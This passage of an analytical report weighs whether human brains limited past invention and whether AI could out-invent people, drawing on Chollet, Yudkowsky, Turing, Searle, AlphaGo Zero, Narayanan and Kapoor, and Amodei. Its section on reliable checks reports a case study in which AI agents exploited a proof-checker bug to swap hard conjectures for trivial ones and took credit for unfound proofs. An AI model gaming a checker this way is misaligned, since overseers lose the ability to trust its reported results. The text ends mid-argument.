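François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, used a similar view of intelligence to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He explained his reasoning again in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. He said that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, and is not a property of the brain alone. He thinks Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time, and that many people alive today may be as gifted but go unnoticed because they never meet theirs.

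Chollet argues that civilisation solves the big problems through a network of brains, books, computers and institutions. Science already improves itself by producing better instruments, which make for better science, but he sees no explosion in progress. He cited a study in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries. The ratings showed a flat rate of progress while the resources going into science grew exponentially. He concluded that improving one part of such a system makes another part the bottleneck, so a smarter machine could speed up progress but would not start runaway progress. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of things like tools.

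Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He thought Einstein's example showed very little, because human brains are all much alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so his career can't tell us what a mind with those advantages would achieve. This seems right, and it weakens Chollet's inference from gifted people to machines.

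Yudkowsky's other examples are less conclusive. People built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero overtook all of it after three days of playing against itself. One system beat a collective brain, but Go, like chess, is a favourable case because every game has a clear winner. Chollet allowed that explosive improvement might be possible, to some extent, within a single specialised field.

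In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is so slow. This is a good argument against simply adding up brains, but Kasparov had learned from generations of other players, so his play was hardly the work of a single mind.

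Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers. He guessed that their progress might be only fifty times faster. Chollet could accept that waiting would reduce the speedup and still dispute by how much, and neither had a measurement.

### Millions of machines in the network

Chollet's argument is about one very clever machine. But if invention depends on the number of minds and the connections between them, AI could add many of both. So someone can believe that individual brains never limited technology and still expect AI to make invention much faster. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. They also estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars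 today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

Muthukrishna seems to expect AI to add to the collective brain. According to the investment firm Baillie Gifford's *AI isn’t coming for your job, it’s coming for your mind* (2026), he argues that AI can find patterns across all of human culture that neither individuals nor cultural evolution would have found. His example is Go, where human players studied AI's new strategies and then made better decisions.

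Henrich meant his formula for people, but it also suggests how much machines might add. A digital system can copy itself perfectly, which makes both α and β zero, so skill neither declines nor improves. A million identical copies would preserve what they know better than any human society, but they would need some source of variation to improve on it. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, a study of human culture, finds that a population behaves like a much smaller one when many people learn from one source. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of this.

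Even a million varied minds might add less than one would expect. If α is zero and β is 1, raising N from a thousand to a million less than doubles the improvement in each generation, from about 7.5 to about 14.4. The gain could be far larger on the combination model. Connection alone is not enough on either model, because a crowd can also spread mistakes. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) partly credit legal, political and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds", and a network of AI agents would need some equivalent.

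The larger gain might come from shorter generations. Henrich's formula gives the improvement per round of copying, and a round can take people decades. AI systems could pass on a skill in seconds and go through thousands of rounds while one person grew up. But learners in the model always know who is most skilled, while in practice nobody knows who makes the best fishing nets until the nets have been used.

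## The case that machines only extend human thought

Counting AI systems as extra members of a collective brain assumes that they have something of their own to contribute. Some critics argue that they don't, because a computer contains only what people put into it, as instructions or examples, so it can extend human thinking but cannot go beyond it. If these critics are right, premise 4 is false and the limits of human brains apply to AI too.

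### Lovelace and Turing

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace published the oldest version of this argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace warned her readers against exaggerated hopes for the engine. She did not expect it to devise new methods, but she thought it could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, as long as people knew which operations to carry out. Her example was a list of about 295 numbers describing how the Moon departs from a regular orbit. Different astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them, and the engine would eliminate arithmetic errors.

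Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave several replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that she had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that originated things, if such a machine was possible.

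Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never surprise people, and said that machines often surprised him. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs. But surprise is a poor test of originality because it depends on what the observer failed to work out, and Turing admitted that many of his surprises came from doing sums in a hurry.

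Turing's better point was that people expect no surprises from machines because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. They therefore see no merit in working out the consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, but people spent more than two thousand years learning to play it well.

Turing also proposed a machine that learns. He would program something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and teach it, partly with rewards and punishments. He had tried this with one simple machine, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He also noted that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times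 before learning it. Turing therefore wanted to give the machine instructions in a language as well.

Developers now use a similar combination, pre-training on text and then reinforcement learning. But this revives Lovelace's objection in another form. If most of a machine's knowledge comes from human writing, perhaps it can only give people back their own ideas.

### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle attacked a different claim, that a computer could understand anything. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the book to send back correct answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand language either.

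Philosophers still dispute Searle's argument, but a machine might invent even if he is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he was attacking "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands, and not "weak AI", the view that computers are useful because they can simulate mental abilities. It also describes a chess program that Turing wrote for a person to carry out on paper. The person could win without knowing how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for chess moves. Similarly, if the man in Searle's room passed out the design for a quieter pump, engineers could build it and it would work.

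Understanding may matter more for recognising that a result is important. If this requires real understanding, somebody outside the room would have to do it. But where usefulness can be measured, a program does much the same job by keeping whichever design scores best.

### AI as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a modern version of Lovelace's case. The four researchers, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, think large models let people use information that others have gathered, as writing, print and libraries do. They think it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents.

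Models also reorganise that information, as markets do. A market price sums up many facts about supply and demand in a single number, which buyers can use without knowing those facts. A language model compresses a large body of text, losing some of the detail, and can produce new text from what is left. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

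People contribute to language models at every stage. They wrote the training text, tens of thousands of workers rate the models' answers, and users have to think of good questions. Farrell and colleagues contrast language models with people and other animals, who act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. On this view, a language model is a better way of copying, but the collective brain still depends on people to create what is copied. Farrell and colleagues also expect language models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations, where inventors often work.

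They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not find things out for itself, since human brains do, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from doing so.

Calling AI a cultural technology does not settle whether it can invent. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest that models could find patterns across human knowledge that no single person can see. If Arthur is right that inventions are combinations of earlier ones, finding such patterns is part of inventing.

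*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes language models as simplified summaries of their training text, with later processing that makes them seem more natural and lets them do more complex tasks. That processing may do more than this suggests. The account fits training on people's ratings better than reinforcement learning against a correctness check, which does not limit a model to ideas people have already had. Shalizi (2025) had called the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval", but retrieval is a poor description of the new mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

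### Learning from what people do

Acemoglu doubts that AI will do better than the people it learns from, but only on what *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) calls hard-to-learn tasks. In these, unlike easy-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success. A system trained to copy people on such a task scores best when it does exactly what they would have done, mistakes included, so it may be faster and cheaper than they are but not better.

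This limit is not quite as firm as it sounds, because people make different mistakes. Suppose three doctors each get a yes-or-no diagnosis right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A system that learned to give the majority's answer would therefore be right about 78% of the time, more often than any of its teachers. But it could not correct a mistake that all three make, and an inventor often has to reject something that everyone believes.

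Acemoglu used the distinction to forecast AI's economic effects. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years, and perhaps by less because the early evidence comes from easy tasks. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. This method estimates the value of doing existing work more cheaply, so it is not good evidence about whether AI can invent new things.

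### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit on the concepts available to AI systems, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. The hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on human work may be confined to human concepts. People formed concepts such as force and causality through long experience with the physical world, and the systems took them over ready-made. The systems might combine these concepts faster than any person and remember more of them, but never form a new one.

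Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person made that leap either. In the more than two centuries between Newton and Einstein, physicists built new instruments and made measurements that nobody before Newton could have made. A fairer question is whether the model could take a single step, such as inventing calculus, given the observations Newton had. The thought experiment does not answer that, and Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as an open question.

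Lerchner, whose reasoning resembles Searle's, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic concepts, because only a being that has experiences can connect symbols with physical reality. Searle's conclusion was about understanding, but Lerchner's is also about what machines can achieve, so one clearly new and useful concept from a machine would count against Lerchner's argument. People might disagree about whether a concept was new, since most new concepts are partly made of old ones.

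If the barrier exists, there may be ways around it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AI systems could achieve more than people even if no single system could. Alternatively, a system could form concepts from raw sensor data and test them against the world. But it would have to wait for chemical reactions and other physical processes, so it might progress no faster than experimental science.

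### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Defenders of premise 4 reply that a machine can overtake its teachers if it has a reliable way to check its own attempts. Their standard example is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, as the economist Carl Benedikt Frey recalled in a 2026 article in the Taipei Times. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, used none and learned as follows:

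1. Programmers gave it the rules and a neural network with random connections. For any position, the network suggested moves and predicted the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). At first its suggestions were worthless.
2. Before each move, the program looked ahead. It tried out the moves that the network suggested, along with possible replies, and counted which ones led to good positions. This search usually found a better move than the network's first guess.
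3. The program played both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determined the winner.
4. An algorithm adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves the search had preferred, and its predictions came closer to the actual result. If it had predicted +0.8 and lost, the squared error was (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24. If it had predicted −0.8, the error was only 0.04.
5. The better network made the next search better, which provided better moves to learn from, and the cycle began again.

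After three days and nearly five million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

Under Turing's limit on rewards, the program's wins and losses gave it only about five million bits of information at most, or less than a megabyte, at one bit per game. It worked out the rest from the rules, the kind of work that Turing thought people undervalued.

Whether Lovelace's sentence is true of AlphaGo Zero depends on how one reads it. Its developers knew how to order the program to learn, and every step followed from their instructions. But they could not have ordered the moves it eventually made, because they did not know them. If "originate" means finding a good method that nobody supplied, the program originated something.

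The modern objections still apply, but more narrowly. Go has an objective result, so it is an easy-to-learn task in Acemoglu's sense. Farrell and colleagues were writing about models trained on human culture, which AlphaGo Zero was not. Supporters of the abstraction barrier can point out that people had already divided the game into stones, points and legal moves, so the program never had to find concepts in a messy physical world.

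Developers can train language models in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues think a model's own best attempts could provide training material just beyond what it can already do. They also report evidence that a model trained repeatedly on its own output, without such selection, stops improving or gets worse.

### Weaknesses in Go programs

In 2023 researchers showed that a human amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. Frey concludes that machines that seem superior to people can still have systematic weaknesses, and that people and machines will do better together wherever their weaknesses differ.

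The finding does show a gap in learning from a reliable check. A program that plays itself gets feedback only on the positions it reaches, so if neither side ever tries a strange plan, it never learns to answer one. But the case is less favourable to people than Frey implies, because the researchers found the winning method by training another program to look for weaknesses, and the amateur learned it from that program's games.

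In 2024 researchers tried to defend the programs by training them on such attacks and by changing the design of the network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. This is a serious problem when a system must be safe in every situation, but it matters less for invention, because an inventor can fail many times and needs only one design that works.

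### Where reliable checks exist

How far the reply extends beyond games depends on how much of invention has a check that is quick, cheap and hard to fool.

| Field | Quick check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules determine the winner | Positions that never came up in training |
| Mathematical proof | A program confirms that each step follows | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
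| Software | Tests compare the output with the expected result | Faults that no test covers |
| Engineering design | A simulation predicts performance | Anything the simulation gets wrong |
| New medicines | Laboratory tests, for some properties | Whether the drug helps patients |
| Management and policy | Usually none | Whether a decision was a good one, which people may still dispute years later |

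Even a proof checker can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the checker that let agents replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents pointed out the cheating and tried to alert the organisers. The agents that cheated received credit for proofs they had not found. A high score is therefore good evidence of a discovery only if somebody has examined how the system got it.

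New concepts are especially hard to reward. A checker can confirm a proof as soon as a machine writes it, but the value of a concept such as force depends on what people can later do with it. Developers could perhaps score a new mathematical concept by how many proofs it shortens, but in physics or biology they would have to wait for experiments.

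## The case that thinking is not the scarce part of invention

Some critics of the argument accept that machines may come to think better than people, but doubt that this would change invention very much. They believe that the wait for experiments, a lack of practical know-how and slow adoption hold technology back far more often than a lack of good thinking does. If they are right, premise 3 is false, and AI would remove a limit that seldom mattered.

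### Kelly on "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this case in a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

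Kelly argued that simulating a cell would not remove the need for slow experiments, because a simulation runs faster than the real cell only by leaving something out. Researchers then have to check the simulation against the real cell, at the cell's own pace. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

Useful simulations are rarely complete, though he is right about the ones that are. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years almost instantly, because they can ignore nearly everything about the planet except its mass, position and speed. Once a model has passed enough checks, researchers can use it many times without waiting. Simulation helps less with a cell, because nobody knows which details are safe to leave out.

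Kelly also denied that intelligence has a single scale on which a machine could rank above people. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. He expected many kinds of machine mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that a strong advantage on one or two dimensions might be decisive, as it was for the Spanish conquistadors, although smallpox and local allies helped them too. For invention, a simpler reply is that a machine needs only the abilities the problem requires. A calculator does arithmetic far faster than an engineer without being more intelligent than her. The lack of a single scale of intelligence is therefore a reason to doubt that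 one machine would be the best inventor in every field, but it doesn't suggest that machines will invent little.

Kelly's position was milder than his vocabulary suggests. He expected AI to speed up discovery significantly, partly by generating questions no person would ask, and he admitted that he could be wrong about superhuman AI. He mainly denied that the results would be instant.

### The speeds of invention, application and diffusion

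The best-known recent version of the case comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because AI methods, the products built on them and people's adoption of those products all move at different speeds. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide adoption into two stages and list what slows each one:

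| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers improve AI methods | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Organisations and institutions change how they work | Firms, laws and social norms change slowly |

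Narayanan compares AI adoption to the electrification of factories, which required owners to reorganise production. He told O'Reilly, the technology publisher, that adoption depends on how fast human behaviour can change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, he and Kapoor reported that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But use rose dramatically, they reported, once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, so a better product can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption quickly.

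"Invention" in this scheme means inventing better AI, not what AI might invent. Most of the delays in the table are delays in diffusion, which the four premises don't cover.

Slow adoption can slow invention when a system has to learn from use. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Each improvement then has to wait until people have used the previous one. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this waiting, but only in fields where results can be checked automatically.

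Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI often speeds up the wrong steps. Earlier technologies have already made many office and laboratory tasks quick, so the slow steps that remain tend to depend on regulation or other outside constraints. In *Could AI slow science?*, they went further and suggested that AI could make science worse. According to the summary in *How AI could slow scientific progress*, they feared it would add to overproduction, bad software practices and poor incentives. A commenter there objected that these were problems with the language models of July 2025, whereas the leaders of AI companies were making predictions about much better systems. This is a fair objection to *Could AI slow science?*, but not to their broader claim, which is that AI's effects will be gradual even if it keeps improving rapidly.

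### Intelligence, power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), replace "intelligence" with capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. The people who first settled Tasmania had much the same brains as a modern engineer, but they could not have built an aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, rather than from biology. If they are right, premise 2 is about the wrong limit, because an inventor with tools can do more than an unaided brain can.

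The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed, arguing that evolution on the African savanna would not have made people as good as possible at modern tasks such as forecasting, so machines could well do better. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had assumed the biological view they reject. Both sides accept that training, data and tools improve human performance, so they differ mainly over how much more could be gained from better thinking once people have all three.

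Narayanan's slides give examples of three kinds of limit on human ability:

- Computation limits people at chess, so a faster machine beats them easily.
- Writing has an intrinsic limit, so extra computing power gives less of an advantage.
- Medical research lacks knowledge, which someone has to get from the world.

He and Kapoor think that few tasks are like chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By the first half of 2026, language models were better at forecasting than the typical member of the public, but not yet better than the best forecasters. AI has also out-argued people in controlled experiments. This weakens the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because someone can lose an argument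 and still not act against their own interests.

Invention includes all three kinds of task. Proving a theorem is fairly similar to playing chess, while finding a drug depends mostly on knowledge that nobody has yet. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about medicine, machines could invent much faster than people in mathematics and software.

### Their writing in 2026

In May 2026, in a newsletter named after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan still held that many "speed limits" delay the economic effects of a new AI capability. They based their views on misuse on a different argument, because someone using AI to cause harm doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it. The same exception seems to apply to some inventors, such as a programmer working alone, who can use an AI system on the day it comes out without anyone's approval.

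Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that students often build simple operating systems as coursework. The case therefore showed little about whether agents can create new kinds of software. But the five accepted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

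In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) found that average economic growth and low unemployment fitted Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The main argument against it, he wrote, is that AI systems may start to build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded in their guide that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if this happened. They still did not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because a better design does not remove bottlenecks outside the AI itself.

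*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects gradual progress, over a few decades, to something very like AGI. If that is his view, Narayanan and his opponents disagree more about the pace of change than about where it leads.

### Frey's chain of steps

In his Taipei Times article, Frey disputes Good's claim about the "last invention" by comparing discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines and software, but it broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, AI might speed up early medical research but still not help patients if it cannot get a drug through clinical trials, manufacture it at scale and win approval.

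Of these steps, only the trials are part of invention as this report defines it. Manufacturing and approval mostly affect diffusion. Physical tests slow other fields too. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, and gives the examples of running particle accelerators, collecting samples from the ocean floor and certifying aircraft as safe. He also lists the cost of equipment, such as a $10 billion telescope. He thinks even very powerful AI would address only some of these bottlenecks.

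However, better thinking can reduce the number of tests needed, even when it cannot speed up each test. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise the success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers would test five drugs for each success instead of ten. Challenger is an imperfect comparison because a shuttle launch needs every part to work the first time, whereas researchers can try many drugs and keep the one that works.

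Frey also argues that AI would have to outperform people using AI, not just people working alone. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Eventually the person had nothing useful to add. Invention is much less orderly than chess, so human help may be useful for longer.

If people remain useful partners to machines, Good's conclusion is wrong, because people would still be inventing. But human brains could still have held technology back. A team of people and machines that invented ten times as fast as people alone would be good evidence that thinking had been scarce.

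### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and reading a description of cycling does not teach anyone to ride. In a factory or laboratory, such knowledge may also belong to a group, because each person knows only one part of the work.

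Frey uses the Ford Model T as an example of know-how that blueprints could not convey. Delegations from Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and elsewhere visited Ford's factories to learn how workers sequenced tasks, used tools and solved daily problems. Toyota's production system was also hard to copy because it depended on its workers' routines and culture. Frey adds that industries would not cluster in places like Silicon Valley if know-how were easy to transfer.

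The usual reply is that neural networks learn from examples, so people do not need to put their knowledge into words. That is how the networks learned to recognise faces, which people do easily but cannot reduce to rules. On this view, the obstacle is a lack of recordings, which companies could make by installing cameras, microphones and sensors. Frey answers that workers may not cooperate, that constant recording would conflict with European privacy law, and that some know-how cannot be digitised.

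His legal point applies to recording people, so it has less force if AI agents run laboratory equipment themselves and learn from their own mistakes, as critics of the normal-technology view expect. Practice would still take time and materials. But Toyota has to train each new worker, while what one copy of an AI learned could pass to all the others, an advantage that Genewein and colleagues describe.

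Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports another reply in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told him that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. They collect this knowledge through their ordinary business. But recording what customers buy is much easier than recording how a technician adjusts a machine.

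The need for tacit knowledge can also protect people. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that making a biological weapon takes materials, special equipment and practical know-how as well as information. If agents become good at acquiring know-how, both useful inventions and weapons will become easier to make.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei accepts most of these limits and still expects very fast progress. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that such AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

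He frames the problem in terms of marginal returns, the extra output from a little more of one input. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks what else would run short if intelligence were plentiful, and gives five answers. He expects AI to find ways around some of them over time:

| Limiting factor | Example | What AI might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace | Find ways to learn from cells in a dish instead of live animals |
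| Need for data | Physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between theories | Help to build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors soon ruin predictions about a chaotic system | Predict only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements | Make trials more efficient or less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

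The list omits money, which Duraisamy includes. A million machine biologists would need many laboratories, which someone would have to pay for.

Amodei agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that self-improving AI would eventually reach limits other than intelligence. He disagrees with them and Kelly about how much faster research could go before then.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He reasons as follows:

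1. A few discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as gene sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. More talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.
3. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.
4. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them, so ten times the rate gives 50 years of progress in 5, or 100 in 10.

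In this scenario, AI would act as what Amodei calls a "virtual biologist". As well as analysing data, it would design experiments and carry them out by controlling laboratory robots or giving instructions to people. This is his answer to the objection that thinking cannot produce new data.

He does not expect 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. Suppose a project needs six rounds of experiments, each lasting two months and building on the one before. More researchers could run a thousand such projects at once and produce more results, but each project would still take a year.

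Amodei gives several reasons for the second step, which is the crucial one. The same few people often make major discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many successful projects were cheap, so large budgets cannot have been essential. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. He says biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing.

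These reasons are suggestive, but each has another explanation. Scientists who make one major discovery get better laboratories and students, which help them make the next. The history of CRISPR is more mixed than Amodei's summary suggests. In the 1980s researchers noticed some strange repeated DNA but did not know it was part of an immune system. In 2005 several groups compared DNA sequences on computers and found that parts of it matched viruses, which AI might have noticed sooner. But it took years more of laboratory work to show how the system cut DNA. Amodei also mentions that mRNA vaccines suffered from a lack of support. In that case somebody already had the idea, but too few people were willing to back it.

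Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance, so researchers need many patients to detect it. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many, by the usual statistical rule. Amodei notes that regulators approved Covid vaccines in nine months, and he assumes that very effective drugs would take about a year from start to finish. But the vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching Covid. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to wait for healthy people to become ill, however well the drug works.

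Amodei calls his forecast a guess. He has a commercial interest in AI, although he wrote that he tries to avoid sounding like a propagandist. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker argues that faster discovery depends on institutions as well as intelligence, and reports that in February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years.

His most ambitious prediction is that the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He admits in a footnote that even if AI achieved this within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it yet. Ageing takes decades, so researchers would need a reliable early sign, such as a change in the blood, to tell whether a treatment was working.

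## How far human brains held earlier technology back

Premise 3 is that the brain's limits set the pace of past technology or how far it could reach. The evidence for this is indirect, because ideas that people failed to have leave no record. It comes from ancient tools, experiments in which people improve a device over several artificial generations, statistics on modern research, and inventions that people could apparently have made much earlier than they did.

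### The hand axe

The Acheulean hand axe, a stone flaked on both sides into a teardrop or an oval, probably stayed much the same for longer than any other technology. The oldest examples, from Kokiselei near Lake Turkana in Kenya, are about 1.76 million years old. Early humans were still making hand axes about 200,000 years ago, and later in some places. Some 60,000 generations lived between those two dates, at 25 years to a generation.

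*Homo erectus* probably made the first hand axes. Its brain at that time was about 850 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 in modern humans. The makers may have been able to copy a shape and plan a sequence of blows, but unable to imagine a very different tool, such as a stone point fixed to a wooden shaft. If so, the hand axe is an extreme case of premise 3.

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Brains grew by nearly half during the period, and some of the last hand axe makers had brains close to the modern size. Later hand axes are often thinner and more symmetrical than early ones, but the change is small given how much brains grew.

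In 2016 the philosopher Raymond Corbey and three colleagues, including Vaesen and Collard, suggested that hand-axe making was partly inborn, like song in many birds. If so, the brain would also have limited this technology, though through instinct rather than a lack of mental ability. Critics replied that hand axes differ too much from site to site for genes to explain their shape.

There may also have been too few people. In small, scattered groups, an improvement could be lost when the person who made it died, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania. In 2023 geneticists estimated that the ancestors of everyone alive today fell to about 1,280 breeding adults around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists dispute the method, and many hand-axe makers may have left no living descendants, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many hand-axe makers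 there were.

Archaeologists may also be seeing only part of the technology, because stone lasts and wood usually rots. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, waterlogged ground preserved two logs at least 476,000 years old, one notched to fit the other. Wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany are between 200,000 and 300,000 years old. The people who made hand axes may have had many devices of wood, hide and plant fibre that left no trace, so the standstill may have been limited to their stone tools.

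A technology can go unchanged for a long time even if its makers are intelligent. *Culture without copying or selection*, a paper on why traditions last, lists the hand axe alongside children's games and languages. Modern people have passed on parts of those games and languages for centuries with little change. Hand axes also cut up carcasses well, so their makers may have had little reason to replace them.

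Brains and populations both grew over the period, so the hand axe cannot show how much each mattered. The brain very likely made some difference, since chimpanzees, with brains about a third the size of ours, still use little more than sticks and stones. But every inventor in recorded history had a modern brain, and a comparison with *Homo erectus* is weak evidence about whether that brain also limited technology.

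### Stable brains and faster technology

The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. These people already had brains about as large as ours. The rounded shape of the modern brain developed more slowly and was complete by about 35,000 years ago. Human anatomy has barely changed since then, while technology has changed faster and faster. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and practical steam engines about 300 years ago. The first Moon landing came 66 years after the first powered flight.

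Technology sped up while human brains stayed the same, so brains cannot have been the only factor in how fast it advanced. The number of people, the knowledge they inherited, and their tools and institutions all changed.

It does not follow that brains were no limit. Suppose that an inventor can have at most one useful idea in a lifetime:

total ideas = number of inventors × ideas per inventor

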